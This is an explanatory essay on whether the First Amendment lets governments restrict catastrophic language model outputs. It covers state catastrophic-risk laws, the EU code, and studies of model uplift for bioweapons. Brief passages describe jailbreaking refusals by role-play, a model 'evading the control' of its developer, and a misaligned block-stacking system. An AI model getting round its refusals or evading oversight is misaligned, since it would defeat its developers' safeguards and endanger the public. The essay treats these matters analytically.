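# Catastrophic Harms from AI Outputs and the Case for Government Control of Language Models

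## Why restricting a model's answers raises a free speech question

A large language model is a computer program that answers written requests with text, and often with images, computer code or commands to other software. ChatGPT and Grok are well-known products that run on these models. A model's answers are called its outputs. Most are harmless, but a few, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, could help someone kill large numbers of people or cause enormous damage. Some legislators and scholars want governments to restrict these outputs. In the United States, any such restriction raises a question under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

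In March 2023 Benjamin Wittes (2023), who edits the legal site Lawfare, wrote in *A Machine With First Amendment Rights* that companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had created "the first machines with First Amendment rights". He reasoned that the machine's text is expression and the company that runs it has free speech rights, so the government may restrict that text only on the narrow grounds on which it may restrict anyone's speech. Wittes thought this result "cannot be right" but saw no way to avoid it without changing the law.

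In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib argued in 2024 that if courts treated outputs as protected speech, they would block the rules most likely to prevent a disaster, because government restrictions on protected speech must pass the strictest constitutional tests. Salib argues that easier tests should apply because nobody with constitutional rights is speaking when a model replies. Salib told VentureBeat that protected status would be "quite dire for our ability to regulate these systems".

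People who favour protecting AI output as speech mostly worry about government control of answers on subjects other than weapons, such as politics. Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that people are better off if the law recognises AI output as speech than if the government may decide which answers a model gives. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* says that without protection, nothing would stop a government from ordering chatbots to produce only answers that recognise two genders. So anyone who wants the government to have the power to restrict answers about chemical weapons has to explain why that power would not also extend to answers about politics.

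### How a model comes to produce an answer

A government might regulate a language model's answers because the way companies build these models makes it hard to require that they be safe from the start.

Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule. The makers of the early video game Pong, in Salib's example, had to decide how big the court was and how fast the ball moved, and then write rules to match. Nobody writes the rules a language model uses to answer questions. Engineers start with a large network of numbers that do nothing useful yet, and run text through it. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the numbers to make the real word slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the text was equivalent to roughly ninety million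 novels, and the finished network had well over a hundred billion numbers. These learned numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

A language model's makers cannot list its answers in advance. They don't want to, because the product sells on its ability to respond to nearly any request, including requests on subjects they know nothing about. They also can't work the answers out from the weights. An engineer can look at every number in the file, but the calculation that connects them is far too complicated to follow by hand, and researchers who try to decode it have so far explained only parts. Most products also pick each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers.

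From this Salib concludes that a legislature cannot usefully require "safe code", because no inspector could recognise it, and cannot prescribe training text that would guarantee a safe result. A regulator can instead let the company train the model, then put questions to it and attach legal consequences to what it produces. Salib accepts that other measures can help. Keeping critical systems off the internet, for instance, would limit some cyberattacks but do nothing about a homemade biological virus.

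Developers do have some influence over the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Salib describes, people give the trained model requests and rate its replies for qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and danger. Further training then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. If raters reward "I can't help with that" whenever someone asks about poisons, the model will usually refuse such requests. But the adjustment has to be small, because a large one would damage the model's ability to write coherent text, and most of what the model learned earlier stays in place. Refusal training therefore makes dangerous answers rarer but leaves the model able to give them. Users of GPT-4 soon found wordings that got around its refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking. One was to ask the model to play a criminal.

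This unreliability affects how much a law would have to restrict. Suppose a tester finds that a model refuses to explain a military nerve agent but will explain tear gas. Salib would treat the tear gas answer as a warning that some user, out of millions, will find wording that gets the model to explain the nerve agent. To catch the most dangerous outputs reliably, a rule would therefore also need to restrict a buffer zone of milder ones. Salib's examples of milder outputs are explanations of tear gas and rat poison.

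So far this describes a chatbot, whose output only appears on a screen until a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model that other software connects to tools and allows to work through a task over many steps, so some of its outputs are commands that take effect without anyone reading them first. Turning a model into an agent can be fairly simple. In a 2023 experiment that Salib cites, researchers gave a language model a long-term memory and a routine for reviewing it, and the resulting characters spent several days in a simulated town organising a Valentine's Day party and inviting guests. Although a model produces both as strings of text, a paragraph of advice looks like speech, while a command that moves money or opens a valve looks much more like an act.

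### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment restrains the government but generally not private firms. It covers statutes, informal policies and individual prosecutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Freedom of Speech* (2024). A company's own policy of refusing certain questions is therefore not government control, and a company such as OpenAI needs no constitutional justification for it.

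Wittes's argument depends on this asymmetry. OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT or shut it down, but an order from Congress to do either would raise a First Amendment question, because OpenAI has a right to operate the machine. Wittes compares OpenAI to the company that owns the *New York Times*, which also uses staff and machines to produce expressive material. People write what a newspaper prints, whereas ChatGPT composes the text itself, but Wittes thinks current law gives that difference no weight. This is the weakest point in the argument, since a company can have speech rights without everything its machines produce being an exercise of them. Alan Rozenshtein (2023) responded within days in *ChatGPT and the First Amendment*, asking whose rights were at issue. He pointed to users, who may have a constitutional interest, called a listener's right, in receiving information regardless of who or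 what produced it.

Wittes is speaking figuratively when he calls unplugging ChatGPT the "ultimate kind of prior restraint". In law, a prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops expression before it occurs, rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts are far more suspicious of prior restraint than of later punishment, partly because the public never gets to judge what the censor stopped. Salib's proposals include measures of both kinds. A fine for each dangerous answer is later punishment. An order that keeps a model off the market because it did badly in testing is harder to classify, because it blocks a product, as a safety regulator might block a car, but also blocks everything the model would have written.

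### Content, and the tests that follow from it

Judges next ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to expression because of its topic or message. A content-neutral law applies for some other reason, such as a concert's volume. The distinction can be hard to draw. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) compares two Supreme Court cases about signs. One town restricted "political" signs more than "ideological" ones, and the Court held in 2015 that this was content-based. Austin put tighter limits on signs that advertised something at another location, and in 2022 the Court held that this was content-neutral, even though an inspector had to read the sign to apply the rule. A law can also fail despite neutral wording. In 1990 the Court threw out a prosecution under a flag-burning statute that didn't mention any message, because Congress had passed the statute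 to suppress a message.

A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which in practice means that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same end. The government rarely succeeds, though Salib points out that the test is not always fatal, contrary to how it is commonly described.

Content-neutral laws and most restrictions on advertising face intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest must be important rather than compelling, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive option. Under either test, the government must show that the harm is real and not just conjecture, and a serious purpose may not be enough without evidence.

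Under a much weaker test, the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest. Salib takes this test from *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist writer whom American academics wanted to hear in person. The academics had an interest in listening, but the writer was a foreigner abroad with no First Amendment rights. Salib thinks a language model is in roughly the same position as the writer. His argument is a proposal rather than settled law, and it relies on an analogy to immigration law, where courts defer to the government more than usual.

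Some categories of speech get little or no First Amendment protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, fighting words (face-to-face insults likely to provoke violence), true threats, speech integral to criminal conduct, and child sexual abuse material. Dangerous technical information is not on the list. The government may usually punish speech in the listed categories because of its content, as long as it does so evenhandedly. The Supreme Court has narrowed many of these categories over time and has been reluctant to add more, refusing to add violent entertainment or depictions of animal cruelty.

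### One law under three tests

Suppose Congress bans companies from offering a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a chemical weapon such as VX. The model's explanation doesn't clearly fit any of the categories of speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. Incitement, for example, means urging people to break the law imminently when they are likely to do so, and giving instructions is not the same as urging someone to act.

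The law also looks content-based. As Salib says, the only way to tell forbidden instructions for a toxin from permitted instructions for bubble bath is by their content. The government might cite a 2022 appeals court ruling about computer code. The court assumed that writing code is protected speech, but held that a ban on distributing tools for bypassing copyright locks was content-neutral because it targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. That reasoning could have some force for a program that attacks a computer, but it seems weaker for a recipe, which, like ordinary speech, does nothing until a person reads and understands it.

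If the court applies strict scrutiny, the narrow version of the law might survive. Preventing chemical attacks is very likely a compelling interest, and Salib thinks a rule confined to the very worst outputs could pass. But challengers could propose less restrictive measures, such as tighter control of the ingredients, and demand evidence that the model's explanation adds anything to what a determined person can find in a library.

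Adding the buffer zone would extend the law to answers about rat poison and tear gas. Salib expects this broader law to run into trouble and cites *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), in which the Supreme Court kept a federal law on sexual material online from taking effect because filtering software might protect children while restricting adults' speech less. A chemistry student with an ordinary question about pesticides is in much the same position as those adults. Salib also worries that a law narrow enough to survive in court might stop very little, because anyone with a good jailbreak could still get instructions for the nerve agent.

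Intermediate scrutiny would apply if the court regarded the model as a tool for producing speech rather than as a speaker. The buffer zone would then have a decent chance of surviving, provided the government can show that models that give away the milder recipes are easier to trick into giving away the worse ones. The zone's extent would matter a lot, since a ban on answers about rat poison might pass where a ban on all of toxicology would not. It would also help the government that the law would close only one channel, leaving people free to read about chemistry elsewhere. That argument is somewhat awkward, because the ban achieves less the more freely the same information circulates elsewhere.

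Both versions, including the buffer zone, would almost certainly survive the "legitimate interest" test. This worries those who favour protection, because such an easy test may give courts little basis for blocking the order about genders. Salib doesn't think every restriction would pass even the easier tests, and expects rules against racist and bigoted outputs to be the least likely to pass.

Congress could thus pass the same words, aimed at the same weapon, and win or lose according to which test the judges picked.

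### The choice the courts have yet to make

Companies now regularly claim free speech protection for what their chatbots produce, but as of July 2026 the courts had not definitively decided whether they have it, according to Anika Collier Navaroli (2026) in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*. The courts had come closest in a suit over a teenager's suicide against Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with artificial characters. In 2025, the judge accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that early stage to hold that the words were protected speech. The headline of the law firm Akin's article on the ruling, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, therefore overstates it. The parties later settled. In another case, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University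 shooting in which her husband died. She argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, as Law360 reported in October 2026 in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Those are private claims for damages. A Minnesota case directly tests a government restriction, though the outputs are harmful rather than catastrophic. A state law in force from August 1, 2026 bars companies from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic fake nude. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) puts the fine at up to $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued. A district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, but on October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, MPR News reported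 in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI argues that the law is a content-based restriction on speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's page tracking the suit, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. If the appeals court agrees and treats the images as protected, Minnesota will have to meet strict scrutiny, and a state that banned nerve agent recipes could expect the same argument.

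## What makes an output potentially catastrophic

A law against catastrophic outputs has to define them. Roughly, an output is potentially catastrophic if it could materially contribute to mass casualties or very large damage. A working recipe for a nerve agent clearly qualifies. People often disagree about less clear cases because they use different criteria: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would reach, or how much difference the model made.

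Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. It depends only partly on the number of people affected. A one-hour power cut affecting ten million people is much less severe than a poisoning that kills a hundred. Severity also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A bank can sometimes recover stolen money, but nobody can call back a virus that has started to spread. Probability is separate, because an enormous harm can still be very unlikely.

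Uplift is how much a model's help raises someone's chance of causing harm, compared with the same person using other available sources. Suppose someone planning an attack that would kill 10,000 people has a one in a million chance of succeeding with a library and a search engine, and a model raises that to three in a million. The expected death toll, the chance of success multiplied by the number of deaths, rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Now suppose a model gives a man who plans to shoot a neighbour a tip that raises his chance of killing him from 50 to 52 percent. That also adds 0.02 to the expected toll. Anyone who wants the law to be stricter about the mass attack than about the shooting is therefore giving severity more weight than it already has in the expected toll.

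The totals also depend on how many people try. If a thousand people attempted the mass attack, the model's help would add twenty expected deaths. Nobody knows these numbers with any precision for real attacks.

### The definitions legislators have written

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a company's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people,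 or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
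- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York first used a different definition. The version of its RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm", which required at least 100 people dead or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. According to Cooley, amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 removed this ban and replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is almost identical to California's, and its casualty threshold is roughly half the original one.

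Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds and list of causes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing a "core regulatory template", to which Illinois adds mandatory outside audits.

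All three replaced a more ambitious proposal, California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower". A March 2024 draft of SB 1047 made uplift part of the definition by covering harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The later version used "critical harm", which the legal blog Inside Global Tech summarises as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from listed causes, plus other grave harms of comparable severity. That last category would have let regulators address dangers that nobody had thought of in 2024, but companies would have had to guess what it covered.

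The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", and sets no casualty or damage figure. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples including major accidents and harm to democratic processes. European regulators currently treat a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The threshold in the American state laws is ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

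| Law | Term | Size of harm | Causes or risks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Critical harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; unsupervised acts that would be crimes; comparably severe harms |
| California SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with the same weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evading control |
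| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Systemic risk | No figure | The same weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; other risks the company identifies |

The American definition measures severity in casualties and dollars. It covers probability only loosely, because it sets no number for "foreseeable and material." Whether the harm can be reversed makes no difference, so a theft of $2 billion that police reversed a week later would seem to count, while an incident that permanently blinded 40 people would not. The states also exclude any fall in the value of shares, so share losses from a crash set off by a model's false news story would not count, however large. The European code is more flexible. CSET describes it as requiring companies to assess likelihood and severity, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. That flexibility suits a duty to assess risks, but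 it would be much harder to defend in a law that punished particular answers, because a company could not tell beforehand which answers were illegal.

### Information people can already get

Under all three state laws, the risk from information that a frontier model outputs doesn't count as catastrophic if the information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

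This comes close to a test for uplift, but it compares texts rather than people's chances of success. A novice might get nowhere with a technical paper and then succeed after a model has explained it, answered questions and spotted the mistake in the procedure. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially similar", so it's unclear whether that help would count as substantially similar to the paper. If similarity depends only on the facts, the law doesn't cover most help with published chemistry, but it does cover this kind of coaching if similarity also depends on how usable the facts are.

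The exclusion also differs from uplift when several models can give the same answer. Suppose a free, downloadable model already explains how to make some weapon. A second company's model adds little or no uplift by explaining it again, yet the exclusion doesn't apply, because the only other source is itself an AI model. This is reasonable because otherwise each company could excuse its own dangerous answers by pointing to a competitor's, and the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. The drawback is that a restriction built on the definition might stop one model from giving an answer that users could still get from another.

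SB 1047 instead excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" elsewhere. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this was unclear, and that a company could be liable for supplying public information that an ordinary person wouldn't know. The objection is partly a misreading, because the exclusion depends on what an ordinary person can access, not on what they already know. Still, it's hard to say whether an ordinary person has access to a specialist journal paper that they would have to pay for and need a chemistry degree to understand. SB 53 drops the reference to an ordinary person, which probably widens the exclusion, but it also requires the information to be publicly accessible in a similar form, which narrows it.

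Excluding widely available information removes the cases in which a restriction on speech would be hardest to justify. Stopping a model from repeating what an encyclopedia prints deprives readers of information and protects almost nobody. A government defending a restriction in court would have to show that it reduces a real danger, which would be easier if the law did not cover such facts.

But because of the exclusion, a ban that used SB 53's definition to decide which answers were illegal would miss almost all of the buffer zone that Salib wants rules to cover, since nearly all of that material is in print. A regulator could still treat an answer about tear gas as a warning sign without treating it as a violation. None of the three states currently bans any answers. Their laws mainly require companies to assess catastrophic risks and report on them, but a legislature that later wanted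 a ban could borrow SB 53's definition.

### How an output leads to a disaster

The statutes define risks from models, so the case for controlling outputs needs a further argument. Salib argues that each risk is "the direct result of a certain class of undesirable outputs". The biological risk arises when users can get a model to output genetic sequences or instructions for making a pathogen. Cyberattack risk arises when a model identifies weaknesses in other people's software, writes code to exploit them, or deceives someone into handing over access. Discrimination arises when a model expresses racist attitudes and acts on them. Salib would regulate the outputs because a model that could not produce a given class of them could not create the matching risk.

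Almost by definition, a model does harm only through its outputs, since producing outputs is all it does. It is doubtful that outputs cause harm directly, because the same genetic sequence may help one person design a vaccine and another a weapon, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two uses. Salib's list of harms is also broader than the one in the statutes, because it includes discrimination, which can ruin many lives without killing 50 people or destroying any property.

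A recipe can kill people only if someone wants to use it, can obtain the ingredients, and has the skill to make the substance and survive long enough to release it. Salib concedes much of this about earlier AI systems. Software that proposes new poisons was of little use to an amateur, who needed advanced chemistry just to read the results and couldn't have made the poison anyway. Salib also wrote in 2024 that no AI system at the time was likely to cause large-scale destruction on its own.

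Salib replies that newer systems increasingly supply what the attacker lacks. General-purpose models give instructions in plain English, which reduces the need for expertise, and models that control machines could reduce the need for manual skill. Salib describes PaLM-E, a 2023 Google system that connected a language model to a small one-armed robot. When told that someone had spilled a drink, the system planned to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over, and it changed its plans when something got in the way. Researchers have also built robots that carry out multi-step chemical syntheses. Salib infers from these examples that a malicious person with ordinary laboratory equipment may soon be able to automate a large attack. But fetching a sponge is much simpler than making a nerve agent, and the inference depends heavily on progress that had not happened when Salib wrote.

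Salib also argues that some disasters may not require a malicious person. Engineers once tried to train a simple AI system to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The system learned to turn the red block upside down instead. It scored well without doing what the engineers wanted, a failure that researchers call misalignment. Salib worries that a far more capable system, running a factory or an investment fund, could do great damage through the same kind of failure. SB 53's clause about a model "evading the control" of its developer or user reflects a similar concern, and doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm.

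These replies don't fully answer the objection. If an attack needs both a recipe and a rare ingredient, controlling the ingredient stops it as well as controlling the recipe does. Salib calls other strategies "second-best, at best", because users get harder to police as capable models spread. That ranking is plausible for cyberattacks, where an attacker may need little more than a computer, but it seems too strong for weapons that depend on a material only a few suppliers sell, because controls on the material work no matter where the attacker found the recipe.

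### Outputs that inform, act or deceive

Outputs can cause harm in different ways, and some require more to happen between the output and the harm than others. Some outputs give information to a person, who has to understand it and decide what to do. Others take effect when a computer executes them, as when an agent sends a command that shuts down a pump. A third group causes harm when people believe them, such as a fake message from a bank or a false report that the tap water is safe.

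Salib describes an experiment that had all of these. Language models read the Wikipedia page of every British member of parliament elected in 2019 and wrote a short biography of each. They also wrote simple malicious software and personalised emails to about 600 members. The biographies inform the attacker, the emails work only if a member believes them, and the software acts once somebody runs it.

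The same text can also move from one group to another. Attack code on a screen informs a programmer, who may be studying it to defend against it, but the same code acts when someone runs it. Anyone applying a rule that covers only outputs that act therefore has to consider what the model is connected to as well as what it writes.

The division matters for speech because the usual case for regulating code fits some of the three groups better than others. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defended SB 1047 on the ground that it restricted model weights for what they do, not what they express. It compared a safety rule that kept a model off the market to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison works well for commands to a pump, which, like a fire, have their effect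 whether or not anyone understands a message. It works less well for a recipe, as with the ruling on copyright locks. It works least well for a lie, which has no effect unless someone takes in its message.

### Hard cases

A complete and accurate nerve agent recipe fits SB 53 best. It looks like expert-level assistance with a chemical weapon, and releasing the agent in a crowded place could easily kill or injure more than 50 people. But a company could argue that an equivalent recipe is already public. That argument should fail if the published versions leave out steps that the model supplies. Checking this would require a detailed comparison, which a court could hardly make in public without spreading the missing steps.

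The definition excludes instructions for making rat poison. Rat poison can kill people, but it is a poor weapon against a crowd, and the instructions are easy to find.

A university chemistry lesson is harder to classify, because every chemical attacker needs some chemistry. Ordinary teaching is not assistance in creating a weapon, and textbooks cover the same material. But a user could ask for a series of lessons that are each innocent and together teach how to make one particular substance. A rule that judged answers one at a time would miss this. SB 53 can handle it in principle, because it covers the model's contribution to an incident and doesn't require any single answer to be dangerous.

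SB 53 has a gap for working attack code, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who asks a model for code, checks it and uses it to black out a city has arguably supplied that oversight, so the attack might not count even if it did $5 billion of damage. A court might decide that someone who only pressed a button gave no meaningful oversight, but the text leaves this unclear. According to Inside Global Tech's summary, SB 1047 would have covered a model that "conducts or instructs" an attack on critical infrastructure.

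The casualty threshold excludes advice to one would-be killer, even if the help is decisive and the death nearly certain, because a single death falls 50 short. If a model gave similar advice to a hundred killers who never met, the deaths would probably count as a hundred incidents rather than one. The lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting concerns this kind of help, and it has gone ahead as an ordinary claim for damages without a special definition of catastrophe.

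Suppose a model writes a million lies, each tailored to its recipient. If each lie defrauds its recipient of $1,500, the total loss is $1.5 billion. SB 53's definition includes "theft by false pretense", so the campaign could qualify if no human supervised it and a court treated it as one incident. If the lies instead tell a million voters that their polling places have moved, nobody dies or loses property, so the definition doesn't apply even if the lies change who wins. The European code's category of harmful manipulation could cover them.

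## Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Researchers have tested whether models give the "expert-level assistance" with weapons that SB 53 describes. They have given models exams, asked specialists to judge the models' advice, and watched beginners work in a laboratory with and without a chatbot. The results don't agree very well. Models now outscore virologists on written questions about virology, but in the largest laboratory trial, beginners with models were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with a search engine.

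### The first warnings

The earliest result to alarm people came from drug-discovery software rather than a language model. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment at a small American drug company whose program proposed new molecules and marked down any that it predicted would be toxic. The researchers made it favour toxicity instead, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the toxicity of the new ones was only a prediction, and a list of molecules doesn't explain how to make them. Salib concedes that this kind of software was of little use to an amateur, and a law about language models wouldn't have covered it.

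A year later Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a classroom exercise in *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023). Students with no scientific training tested whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and offered general advice about obtaining them. So the models of the time would discuss the subject with anyone who asked persistently. But the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't measure uplift, and nobody checked whether the advice would have worked.

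The third early result came from ChemCrow, a system that Andres Bran and colleagues built in 2023 by connecting GPT-4 to chemistry programs. It planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and a robotic laboratory made them. This supports Salib's worry that machines could replace an attacker's manual skill. However, the products were harmless, the chemistry was fairly routine, and professionals had built the tools and stocked the laboratory. ChemCrow did not show that an amateur could do anything similar at home, or with a substance that suppliers refuse to sell.

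The first studies with a comparison group found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks or create biological threats. In 2024 Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, had teams plan an imaginary biological attack. Experts rated the plans made with a model no more workable than those made without one. The same year Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave 100 people written questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and neither had participants do laboratory work.

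### Exams that models pass and virologists fail

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems in the laboratory. A typical question describes a failed experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. The scores look low partly because each question contains several statements, and an answer counts only if all of them are marked correctly.

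Models have improved since then. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a score of 58 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Differences of a few points between models mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. The gap between the models and the virologists is much too large to be explained by such changes in the software.

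Troubleshooting is worth testing because experiments often fail and a beginner working alone has nobody to ask. But the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge", not of the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The report also includes results from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts picked for their potential as weapons. This second test is more relevant to the danger, but it still measures only how well a model answers exam questions.

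The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that models were up to 90 percent better than PhD-level experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory work. The institute also asked non-experts to write a plan for recreating a virus. Those with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan as those with only the internet, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that the plans were feasible. This is probably the best evidence that models help beginners, though a beginner with a feasible plan would still have to carry it out.

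### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that next step. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with no safety filters running. Everyone attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

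The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent).

The trial had so few successes that it is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. The specialists and forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

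The secondary results tended to favor the group with models. In that group, 69 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of those without a model, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded with a model and 63 percent without, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers split the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

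After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or even made success slightly less likely. But a fivefold gain, like the one the British institute found for written plans, looks unlikely for bench work, at least with those models.

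The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the second half of the trial. All of these models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

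Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, describes a newer trial that tested, on paper rather than in a lab, whether the model helps people write a virology protocol. The protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures and none was complete, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. Those figures suggest that a usable protocol was still hard to produce, but they don't measure uplift by themselves.

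### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the gap between the exams and the laboratory is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people find hard to put into words and mostly learn by practising or watching someone else. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready but would struggle to write down how. Biologists learn in the same way to keep a sample free of contamination and to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a weapon depends on skills like these, a beginner could still fail with the help of a model that answers every question correctly.

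Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos can show a technique that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to see them as less useful, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

But tacit knowledge can't explain all the results. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because it relies on this kind of skill, yet more than half of the people without models managed it. Assembling DNA went much worse, partly because the models' written answers often contained wrong sequences and materials. A better model could correct those errors. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 human specialists on a test of designing genetic sequences. This was a different task, so the result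 doesn't prove that the obstacle is gone, but the obstacle has probably shrunk. Using the trial to argue that models are harmless therefore means relying partly on errors that newer models make less often.

How much a model helps also depends on who is asking. Experts write the exam questions in the right technical terms, but a beginner may not know what to ask and can't easily spot a wrong answer. Specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. In the trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues suggest that exams may overestimate how much models help untrained people, while their own trial may underestimate what people with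 more practice using models could do.

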